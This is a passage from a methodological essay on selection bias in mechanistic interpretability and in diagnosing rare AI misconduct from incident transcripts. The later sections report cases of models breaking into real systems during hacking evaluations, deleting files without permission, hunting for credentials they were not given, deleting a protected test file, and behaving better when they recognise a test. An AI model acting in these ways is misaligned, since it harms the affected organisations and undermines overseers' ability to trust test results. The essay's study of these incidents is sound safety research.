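| Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of large components were consistent across prompts but not specific to a task. Ablating the circuit for addition, for example, typically damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit did. Circuits of neurons were specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. For most tasks, the neurons that did recur were important. One exception was the indirect-object task, where ablating the task's own neurons made no difference to accuracy.

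Testing necessity only on the target task can't show whether a circuit is specific to that task. To calculate necessity, Li and Subramani take the accuracy after ablating random components, subtract the accuracy after ablating the circuit, and divide the result by the intact model's accuracy. If these accuracies are 80%, 30% and 90%, the necessity is (80 − 30) ÷ 90, or 0.56. Because all three are measured on the target task, the score would be 0.56 whether ablating the circuit left every other ability intact or destroyed them all.

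Ablating random components controls for the number of parts removed, but it doesn't help with this. Li and Subramani drew the random components from outside the circuit, so if the circuit contains the parts that every task needs, the random set will tend to exclude them. Ablating the random set will then do less damage, and the circuit will look important for the target task in particular. This error does come from selection on the behaviour, because every prompt in the test calls for the target task.

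In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were blocks of neurons. Ablating whole blocks might damage a model so badly that accuracy falls to its minimum whichever circuit the researchers ablate, which would hide whether a circuit matters more for its own task. Li and Subramani partly addressed this by ablating only the components in one task's circuit that were missing from another's. This usually damaged other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was ablating components from the addition circuit, which made addition lose 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lose 25%.

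The broad pattern also held with activations replaced by averages instead of zeros, and with a second way of estimating importance, although the specificity of large components rose to 5.4 points. However, changing how importance was estimated affected the circuit more than changing the task did. Circuits found for the same task with the two estimates had an average overlap of 0.23 for large components, while circuits found for two different tasks with the original estimate had an average overlap of 0.56.

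Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable explanation for the overlap, which is that models may learn general-purpose operations and use them for many tasks. The shared components would then be worth studying in themselves. This is plausible, but a researcher who found these components using addition prompts would be wrong to call them the addition circuit.

### Prompts the model gets wrong

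A circuit might reproduce a model's correct answers without reproducing its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They sorted prompts by whether the full model answered correctly, then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model.

GPT-2 small wrongly ranked the repeated name above the correct one on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and the circuits found by three automatic searches by replacing activations outside each circuit with averages.

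| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, which removes connections one at a time | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, which ranks connections using gradients | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Each prompt has only two possible answers, so the 26 heads gave the *correct* name on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. These disagreements hardly affect an average over all prompts. A rule that always names the indirect object would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors, and the 26 heads would agree with the model about 98.8% of the time. Overall agreement therefore can't distinguish a circuit that works as the model does from one that only does the task well.

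Wang and colleagues' circuit correctly predicted the errors they provoked with altered sentences, but it doesn't account for most of the errors the model makes on ordinary prompts.

The gap might arise because errors tend to be answers the model chose by narrow margins, which any small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers chosen by equally narrow margins. For a Llama model on difficult science questions, one circuit matched 80.0% of all the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers with equally narrow margins. Narrow margins therefore explain the gap in that case. On the indirect-object task, the gap remained for every circuit in the table.

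Selecting prompts on which the model succeeds can't be the whole explanation either. The automatic searches included prompts the model got wrong and aimed to match its output probabilities on every prompt. But only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used for the search were errors, so a search could match the model well overall without matching it on errors. In a follow-up with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half the total weight. Agreement with the model on its errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on its correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Over 100,000 prompts, that would mean reproducing about 245 more errors and 7,600 fewer correct answers.

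A circuit may reproduce errors less often than correct answers even when the search prompts include many errors. Errors made up 38% of the search prompts for a Gemma model on the same science questions, but a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced only 54.4% of errors, compared with 80.3% of correct answers. By contrast, a circuit for completing the documentation of computer code reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers.

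The result also depends on the ablation. When it used activations from single three-name sentences instead of averages, the 26 heads reproduced 40.6% of the model's errors, but their agreement on correct answers fell to about 91%. Part of the apparent improvement may come only from the circuit making more mistakes of every kind.

To find what the 26 heads were missing, Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads that, when restored at particular positions in the sentence, would reproduce the model's errors without spoiling its correct answers. They tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. It reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2% for the original circuit, and its agreement with the model's correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Slightly biasing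 the original circuit toward the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

The additions changed the account of how the model works. Wang and colleagues had described heads that discourage the model from copying the repeated name. In the enlarged circuit, information about the object in the sentence altered what these heads did. The researchers tested this on the 137 errors that the additions had recovered. Within the circuit, they replaced the information that the added heads read from the object (a bone, in one example) with information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object. This restored the correct name in 107 cases. The object is irrelevant to who receives it, so researchers studying how the model succeeds had little reason to examine it.

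Models' errors in arithmetic have also been informative. Zhang and colleagues cite Bertolazzi and colleagues, who found that models often accept wrong solutions because they check whether the stated numbers agree with each other, not whether the calculation is right.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Several of the same researchers also tested the scores that people use to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. They then measured how often it gave the intact model's answer on 100 other prompts, including the model's mistakes. (For the greater-than task, they counted any valid later year as correct instead.)

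In pairs of circuits from four automatic search methods, the circuit with worse agreement had the better faithfulness score 13.2% to 24.4% of the time, depending on the method. A better search won't solve this, because researchers who choose circuits by this score may discard the better circuit after finding it.

The ablation method caused many of these mistakes. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues edited published circuits by replacing some components with the same number from outside the circuit, then compared the edited circuits in pairs. For the greater-than task, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced activations with those from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros. The circuits and prompts were the same in both cases. The researchers' explanation is that disabling the rest of the model gives a circuit's components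 unusual inputs, which disrupt some circuits more than others.

To test this explanation, they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 pairs that the score had persistently ranked wrongly, which corrected 96 of the rankings. This is good evidence that the unusual inputs contributed to those mistakes. But because the sample contained only wrongly ranked pairs, we can't tell from it how often the same change would make a correct ranking wrong.

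Including prompts the model gets wrong is better than scoring only those it gets right, but it has little effect on the score when mistakes are rare. If GPT-2 small errs on 0.9% of indirect-object prompts, a test set of 100 will contain about one error. The published circuit's score of 99.00% on this measure is therefore consistent with its failure to reproduce most of the model's errors in the larger study.

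### Several circuits for one task

Finding two different circuits for a task doesn't show that the model has two ways of doing it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They varied only how common the copied items were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran a circuit search three times per condition in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

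Circuits from different bands had different connections, and those for rare items were larger. But Makou and colleagues found that each circuit worked about as well on the other bands, so these differences don't show that the models process rare and common items differently. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits that did the same job.

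This null result is only useful if the test could have found a difference, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers that used different components for two rules. Their method detected the difference. On the copying task, it could reliably detect an advantage of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model. They did not test for differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component.

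When testing a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in it, even though the search selected only some of them. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and made the differences between circuits hard to see.

Redundancy is one reason several circuits can produce the same behaviour. If either of two components is enough to produce it, a search for the smallest sufficient circuit may return either one. Collecting more prompts would not settle which is *the* circuit, a problem statisticians call *non-identifiability*. Méloux and colleagues say that the unstable circuits they found are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because some of the variation may be noise that a better method would remove.

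This problem would remain even with a perfect sample of positive and negative cases, but negative cases might still rule out some candidate circuits. For example, two circuits with equal accuracy can make mistakes on different prompts, and only one of them may fail on the same prompts as the model.

### A guarantee of stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to guarantee that a circuit won't change under small edits to the examples used to find it. Their method works with any automatic circuit search, and with image classifiers as well as language models.

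A researcher starts with examples of one concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, and deletes each example with a fixed probability *p*. They run the search on the remaining examples and repeat the process 1,000 times with different random deletions. They keep a component if they can be confident that the search would include it in more than a share *τ* of such runs, and exclude it if the search would omit it equally reliably. If neither is true, the method gives no verdict and leaves the component out of the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, each verdict would then stay the same after any *r* additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

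r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(p), rounded down

For images, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. They report guarantees for up to 59 changes, but these require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset. By reusing intermediate results, they ran 1,000 searches in only about 2.4 times as long as one search takes.

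The smaller circuits worked well on the tasks used to find them. Certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 58% fewer connections on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and 75% fewer on the greater-than task.

The guarantee covers sampling noise but not selection on the behaviour. It ensures that the circuit would stay the same if one crocodile photograph were replaced with another. A component that the search selects for every concept would appear in nearly every run and pass easily, so a certified circuit may still not be specific to its concept.

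The accuracy test for images has the same weakness. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles. On one difficult set of photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. A circuit that is right on most of the images the network gets wrong is a poor explanation of what the network does with them, though the researchers take such results as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better.

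### Limiting the claim to the tested inputs

Researchers who study circuits can reply that their claims were narrower. On this reading, Wang and colleagues showed only that, on their 15 templates, 26 heads reproduce most of the model's average preference for the right name when the other heads are replaced by their averages over three-name sentences. None of the later experiments contradicts this. Miller and colleagues themselves argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so a score from a different ablation may measure something different.

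This reply holds for many of the failures. A circuit for indirect objects doesn't have to work on other kinds of sentence, and a change in its score when researchers measure something else isn't a reason to reject it.

But some of the failures occurred on inputs that the claim covers. The 884 prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong came from the same templates as the ones it got right, and those templates also produced both name orders. A researcher could limit the claim to prompts that the model answers correctly. They would then have to run the model on each new prompt and check its answer to know whether the claim applied, and they could not use the circuit to explain the model's errors.

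A limited claim is also less useful to someone who wants to change the model. Li and Subramani point out that editing a block of neurons to alter one fact may affect other behaviours that use the same block. Tests on prompts about that fact can't reveal those effects.

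## Can the cause of a rare misbehaviour be found from the incidents alone?

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on about one indirect-object prompt in 113, so researchers can collect hundreds of its errors. Serious misconduct by current AI systems can be much rarer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The news site Forkast reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500.

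A transcript records what a model read, wrote and did in one run. Investigators can read six transcripts line by line but not 141,000, so they know far more about the runs that went wrong than about the rest.

### A feature that looks decisive

Suppose that misconduct occurs once in 10,000 runs, and that a certain feature is active in 90% of misconduct transcripts and 2% of ordinary ones. In a million runs, the four cells are:

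| | Misconduct | No misconduct | Share with misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature active** | 90 | 19,998 | 0.45% |
| **Feature inactive** | 10 | 979,902 | 0.001% |

An alarm that went off whenever the feature was active would go off 223 times for each real case of misconduct, even though comparing 90% with 2% makes the feature look decisive.

This doesn't show that the feature is harmless. Misconduct is about 440 times as likely when it is active. If there is no confounding and the feature never prevents misconduct, its probability of necessity is 0.998 and its probability of sufficiency is 0.0045. Under those assumptions, activating the feature would seldom cause misconduct, but switching it off in every run would prevent about 90 of the 100 cases.

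The same counts could also arise if the feature caused nothing. It might be active whenever something blocks the model's task, and blocked tasks might lead the model to break rules through some other mechanism. Or it might only become active in response to the misconduct as the model carries it out.

The incidents alone show only that 90 had the feature and 10 did not, and those counts would be the same if the feature were just as common in ordinary runs. With only six incidents, even the 90% would be uncertain. A feature missing from 39% of incidents in the long run would still appear in all six about one time in twenty.

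Anthropic met a version of this problem when it monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. It looked for features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts, and flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. It then had to discard whole groups of flagged transcripts, such as those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. If misconduct occurred in one run in 10,000 and 1% of runs were flagged, at most 1% of the flagged transcripts could contain misconduct.

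### Did the models believe they were in a simulation?

In the six runs with break-ins, the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner company, it did have access. Anthropic's first explanation was that Claude had come across real systems online and treated them as part of the exercise. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which supported this explanation.

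If the prompts in the uneventful runs contained the same statement, the belief was probably common there too and can't explain why these six runs turned out differently. A commenter on *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* doubted that anyone could even tell what a model believed from its written reasoning, which doesn't capture everything that affects its actions.

In an experiment Anthropic reported in September, researchers varied the suspected cause by editing the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

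This counts against the claim that the model attacked only because it thought the targets were fake. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that the edit raised the model's estimate of real harm only slightly. The model might have stopped if the edit had fully convinced it that the harm would be real.

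Researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model. According to Security Affairs, the copies correctly identified 79% of them as signs of a real system, whereas the model had done so for 1% in its reasoning during the incident. So the model could interpret most of the evidence correctly. But the copies judged one item at a time, while the original was working on a long task and may never have considered most of the items. Examining models' reasoning in runs without incidents would show whether they routinely overlook such evidence.

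### Suppressing the representation of being tested

Developers also want to know what causes good behaviour. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes an attempt to measure this. Researchers used 100 *honeypot* prompts, invented scenarios where a model could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence, and apparently get away with it. They then *inhibited* features and directions related to being tested by steering the model's activations away from them.

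| Scenarios | Mentioned being tested, no steering | Misconduct, no steering | Misconduct, with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot prompts | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypot prompts, inhibiting any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. Misconduct increased for only some of the directions, mostly to between 1% and 5%.

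Without steering, the model never misbehaved on these prompts, so misbehaviour wasn't the reason the researchers chose them. The experiment estimates how often the model's good conduct depended on recognising a test. For these prompts the estimate is at most about one time in eleven, although the true figure could be higher if inhibition only partly removed the recognition. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypot prompts without steering. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part of the newer model's good conduct and that the model had also improved in other ways.

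These percentages don't estimate the rate of misconduct in ordinary use, because researchers wrote the scenarios to tempt the model. Models may also seldom suspect that they are being tested outside tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns when its staff used the model for coding.

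### What random features can rule out

Steering might increase misconduct simply by disrupting the model. In one honeypot scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should, which was unusual for misconduct on these prompts. Anthropic accepts that steering may have slightly degraded the model's reasoning.

As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features, scaled to the same size as the test-related ones. Mentions of being tested fell by less than with the test-related features, and no misconduct occurred. This is good evidence that disturbances of that size don't generally cause misconduct, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all random features increased misconduct, a sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The control also doesn't match every direction in the experiment, because some came from subtracting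 the model's activations on paired prompts, and the researchers didn't scale these to a common size.

Random directions can have sizeable effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models plan stories, one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The directions under study had much larger effects, which still supported the study's conclusion. But without a random control, an effect of 8 points would be weak evidence that the chosen direction had a specific role.

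Comparison with random features can't rule out overlap between concepts. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a direction for evaluation awareness may partly coincide with one that controls safe behaviour directly. Subtracting it would make the model mention tests less and misbehave more, even if recognising a test had no effect on its conduct. A random feature is unlikely to overlap with safe behaviour, so subtracting it would show no effect. Anthropic could not exclude this explanation for Sonnet 4.5, but thought it less likely because the paired prompts did not refer to good or bad behaviour.

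For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a closer control, with directions also built from paired sentences but on neutral subjects, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Inhibiting directions related to evaluation awareness moderately increased misconduct, mainly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Inhibiting the control directions had smaller or non-significant effects. This makes it less likely that the method of building the directions caused the result, but the evaluation-awareness directions may still overlap with safe behaviour.

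A model whose reaction to tests has nothing to do with safety avoids that problem. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, optional labels in computer code, more often when it was being tested. They built their steering direction from the model before this training, and steering with it still made the trained model behave during tests as it did in ordinary use. Overlap with ethics is unlikely to explain a change in coding style. So the method can work, although this result doesn't establish what happened inside Claude.

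### Sorting transcripts by what the model said

An easier approach is to compare transcripts in which a model mentions being tested with transcripts in which it doesn't. But the mention is an outcome of the run, and whatever led to it may also have affected the model's conduct.

Suppose a model recognises a test in half of 1,000 runs and, independently, reasons at length in half. It mentions the test only when it does both. It misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it does not reason at length and in none of the others, so recognising a test has no effect on whether it misbehaves.

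| | Runs | Mentions the test | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test, reasons at length | 250 | Yes | 0 |
| Recognises the test, reasons briefly | 250 | No | 25 |
| Doesn't recognise it, reasons at length | 250 | No | 0 |
| Doesn't recognise it, reasons briefly | 250 | No | 25 |

The model misbehaves in none of the 250 runs in which it mentions the test and in 50 of the other 750 (6.7%), so recognising tests seems to prevent misbehaviour. The bias reverses if we look only at the 750 runs in which the model doesn't mention the test. It misbehaves in 10% of those in which it recognises the test and 5% of those in which it doesn't, so recognition seems to increase misbehaviour.

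The Sonnet 4.5 system card includes a comparison of this kind. Researchers took ten samples for each honeypot prompt, using an earlier version of the model that misbehaved slightly more often. In the 1,000 samples, the model almost never both misbehaved and mentioned being tested. When it didn't mention being tested, activity in the test-related features weakly predicted whether it behaved well. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the features help prevent misconduct in unsteered runs too.

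The bias in the example above would make recognition look harmful in the silent runs, so it can't explain this result, though other biases might. Anthropic also warns that features measured while the model is answering may only reflect what it has already written. When researchers measured them on the prompt alone, the predictions were even weaker.

Selecting incidents by what the model said doesn't avoid the problem. In a set of case studies, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model didn't mention being tested, so that they would better represent real use. Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't rule out subtler forms of evaluation awareness.

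A judging model scored evaluation awareness at 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. A score that high means internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card barely estimates whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a judge who reads that a model recognised a test and then behaved well doesn't know what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised the test.

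Researchers can also change the factor by telling a model that it is being tested. When *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* did this in scenarios that give models a reason to misbehave, misbehaviour fell sharply in Claude Sonnet 4, partially in R1, and hardly at all in Claude Opus 4. The result for Opus 4 is ambiguous, because the statement may add no information if the model was already treating the scenario as a likely test.

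### Restarting an incident just before the act

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also collected real transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. Researchers cut each transcript just before the act and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering.

Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, or towards traits such as "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. Anthropic reports these effects as the difference between the rate with a direction added and the rate with it subtracted, so this doesn't show how often the unsteered model repeated the act.

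The researchers also included negative cases. In unsteered runs, they compared the moments before destructive acts with moments in otherwise similar transcripts before the model paused to think. Positive emotion directions were more active before the destructive acts, which matches the steering results. However, all the restarted transcripts came from incidents, so the steering results don't show whether a "relaxed" direction would cause damage in ordinary work.

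Another of their experiments shows that a feature's activity during an incident can be a misleading guide to its effect. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Inhibiting the feature reduced the search because the model went back to ordinary methods. Amplifying it also reduced the search, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. Someone who had only inhibited the feature would have concluded that it promoted the search, while someone who had only amplified it would have concluded that it suppressed the search. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct and stronger amplification suppressed it.

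The Claude Mythos 5 system card reports that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Even if Anthropic is right, here too the awareness may not cause the actions. It might be restraining the model, and it might be just as common when the model considers a reckless action and decides against it.

### What incidents are good for

Close study of incidents is still worthwhile. Nobody would have thought to test the "unsafe and risky code" feature in both directions without first reading the transcript in which it was active. An incident also proves that a model can do something, even if thousands of other runs are uneventful. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* grouped unintended actions into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around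 a restriction to reach data behind a fee. A developer can start to fix problems like these without knowing how often they occur.

Incidents can also refute a claim that something is necessary for a behaviour, such as the claim that a model cheats only when it is thinking about how it will be graded. An incident refutes this claim only if those thoughts were absent, which is hard to establish. Mythos Preview once deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files. A tool that translates activations into words indicated repeated thoughts about a grader, but the researchers found no active feature for such thoughts. Anthropic suspects that its set of features was too small to include one. An investigator who had only the features might have counted this incident as a counterexample.

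## Which study designs and corrections repair the inference?

An investigator who has only incident transcripts has no negative cases, and the surest remedy is to collect some. The best way to collect them depends on how rare the behaviour is and whether the investigator can intervene or only observe.

### Choosing cases without looking at the behaviour

The simplest design takes *consecutive cases*, meaning every eligible patient, trial or prompt in the order they arrive. The behaviour then doesn't affect which cases enter the study, so all four combinations of suspected cause and behaviour, each present or absent, appear in their natural proportions.

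A researcher can also choose cases by the state of the component, as Hillis and colleagues did when they recruited stroke patients with and without damage to the insula. This distorts how common the damage is, but not how often the deficit accompanies it. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) prove a general version of this in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*. They add a variable to a causal diagram to record whether each case entered the sample. Without outside data, a researcher can recover P(B | C), the probability of the behaviour given the component's state, only if entering the sample is independent of the behaviour among cases with the component in the same state. If this condition fails, collecting more cases the same way or analysing them differently won't help, because populations with different values of P(B | C) could have produced the same sample.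 *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) applies this result to brief events in neural recordings.

The condition can fail even when cases are selected without looking at the behaviour. Suppose a feature in a language model becomes active when a prompt is long or mentions weapons, and mentioning weapons also makes the model refuse, independently of the feature. If a researcher samples only long prompts, the feature will be active in all of them, whether or not they mention weapons. The short prompts left out of the sample activate the feature only if they mention weapons. The sample therefore underestimates how often the model refuses when the feature is active, even though length has no effect of its own on refusal.

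The main drawback of these designs is that they need many cases. In the previous section's example, misconduct occurred once in 10,000 runs. A thousand consecutive runs would contain 0.1 incidents on average, and a thousand runs with the feature active would contain 4.5. But the researcher would still need about 100,000 runs with the feature inactive to expect one incident.

If the model is small enough, researchers can draw so many responses that even a rare behaviour occurs often enough to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) draws 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, so a behaviour with a base rate of one in 100,000 should turn up about 500 times for each prompt. This gives an accurate base rate and an unfiltered set of positives. But the model has only 0.8 billion parameters, the responses are at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the behaviours are ones that a program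 can detect by matching text. Sampling on this scale would not be feasible for an AI agent that takes an hour over each run.

### Matched controls

Ordinary negatives differ from positives in many ways besides the behaviour. Matched controls remove some of these differences. For a movement, the control might be an equally long wait that ended without movement, as in Jeay-Bizot and colleagues' slideshow. For a refused prompt, it might be an answered prompt matched for length, topic and phrasing.

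If the matching is poor, whatever the researcher failed to match can look like an effect of the component. Eftekharizadeh (2026) describes an example in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether a language model that explains its answer draws on the internal information that led to the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points.

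Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. In an early version, the comparison prompts left out the cue, which made them shorter and shifted the position of every later word. This mismatch produced an effect of about the expected size. When a neutral sentence of the same length replaced the cue, the cue-dependent part of the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

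Matching can also be too close. Suppose a component produces a behaviour only by raising a second signal, and the component is active in half of 1,000 cases. The second signal is high in 80% of cases where the component is active and 20% of cases where it is inactive. The behaviour occurs in 50% of cases where the signal is high and 10% of cases where it is low.

| | Positives with the component active | Negatives with the component active |
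|---|---|---|
| All negatives | 70% | 41% |
| Negatives matched on the second signal | 70% | 70% |

A component may cause a behaviour by changing a second signal. If researchers then match cases with and without the behaviour on that signal, the difference in the component between the two groups disappears. Epidemiologists call this *overmatching*. Researchers should match on variables that could influence both the component and the behaviour, but not on variables that the component changes. This assumes they can tell the two kinds of variable apart, which is often what the study was meant to find out.

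The table also shows that matched controls can't replace ordinary negatives for estimating how often the component is active. It is active in 41% of all negatives but 70% of the matched ones, so calculating P(B | C) from the 70% figure would give the wrong answer.

### Sampling positives and negatives separately

When the behaviour is rare, researchers can collect as many positives as they can find and then draw a separate random sample of negatives. This *case-control* design still selects on the behaviour, but it does so explicitly and includes cases both with and without it.

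In population 2, described earlier, the component was active in 95 of 100 positives and 45 of 900 negatives. A researcher who studies all the positives and a random 100 of the negatives will find it active in about 5 of those negatives. The behaviour therefore occurs in about 95% of the sampled cases where the component is active. In the full population the figure is 68% (95 of 140), and the sample inflates it because it contains equal numbers of positives and negatives.

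The *odds ratio* does survive this sampling. It is the odds of the behaviour with the component active, divided by the odds with it inactive, or (*a* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *c*). If the researcher keeps a share *s* of the positives and a share *t* of the negatives, the cells become *sa*, *tb*, *sc* and *td*, and the ratio is

(*sa* × *td*) ÷ (*tb* × *sc*) = (*a* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *c*)

The odds ratio is the same in the sample as in the full population because the shares of cases and non-cases sampled cancel out. In the full population it is (95 × 855) ÷ (45 × 5) = 361, and in the sample of 200 it is (95 × 95) ÷ (5 × 5) = 361.

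Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2011), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, work out when this still holds if selection also depends on other variables, and Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, generalise earlier methods of this kind. The result can fail if selection depends on the component as well as the behaviour. If investigators are more likely to notice misconduct when a certain feature is active, perhaps because the model then writes openly about the misconduct, *s* is larger for cell *a* than for cell *c* and no longer cancels.

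In population 2, the behaviour is about 117 times as likely when the component is active, although the odds ratio of 361 could be misread as "361 times as likely". The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the behaviour is rare whether or not the component is active. With the same activity rates but a base rate of one in 1,000, the behaviour would be 354 times as likely with the component active.

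The researcher can recover P(B | C) by putting the behaviour's base rate, *p*, into Bayes' rule:

P(B | C) = P(C | B)*p* ÷ [P(C | B)*p* + P(C | not B)(1 − *p*)]

With *p* = 0.1, the calculation for population 2 is 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.045), which gives the correct 68%. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl derive a more general form of this correction that allows for other measured variables.

For rare behaviours, P(B | C) depends heavily on P(C | not B), which a small sample of negatives estimates poorly. Suppose the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 cases, and the component is active in 90% of positives and in none of 100 sampled negatives. The component might still be active in up to about 3% of all negatives, so P(B | C) could be anywhere from about 0.3% to nearly 100%.

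Mistakes in labelling cause similar trouble. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the website Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views go to forbidden content. They calculate that if the true rate is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags just 0.1% of acceptable items, about half of everything it flags is a mistake. Failing to flag some forbidden items does less harm to the estimate. If *r* is the share of real positives the labeller catches and *f* the share of negatives it wrongly flags, the correction is

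true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

When the measured rate is only slightly above *f*, a small error in *f* greatly changes the corrected base rate. The correction also doesn't remove the negatives from the flagged cases, so anyone who studies those cases as they stand is studying a mixture of positives and negatives.

### Changing the component in both directions

None of these designs removes confounding, and intervening doesn't remove selection, as Bareinboim and Pearl stress. In a complete experiment, researchers therefore ablate the component in cases where it was active and the behaviour occurred, to estimate the probability of necessity. They also switch it on in cases where it was inactive and the behaviour didn't occur, to estimate the probability of sufficiency. They should report both rates and how they obtained each group of cases.

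The usual control is to make the same change to random components of the same size and type. Eftekharizadeh found that this test can be too easy to pass.

In one Llama model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted very accurately which option the cue had named. Removing it changed the model's explanations more than removing a random direction with similar geometry did, in all three repetitions. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for which option each cue had named and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This direction contained no systematic information about the cue, yet removing it had 61% to 76% of the original effect. So most of the effect seems to have come from the fitting procedure, and the comparison with a random direction had not revealed this.

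The effect was only about 0.3% of the effect of actually changing the cue. Scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, as well as what the labels meant. Still, the control is easy to run, and a researcher who had used only random directions as a control would have reported a specific effect of the cue.

The size of the change to the activations also matters. Removing a direction takes away however much of it the activations contain, and that amount varies between directions even when researchers scale them all to the same length. A fourth model in the same study passed every test on one measure, but removing the cue direction changed the activations about three times as much as removing the scrambled direction, and about twelve times as much as removing the random one. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass but notes that it might reflect only this larger change.

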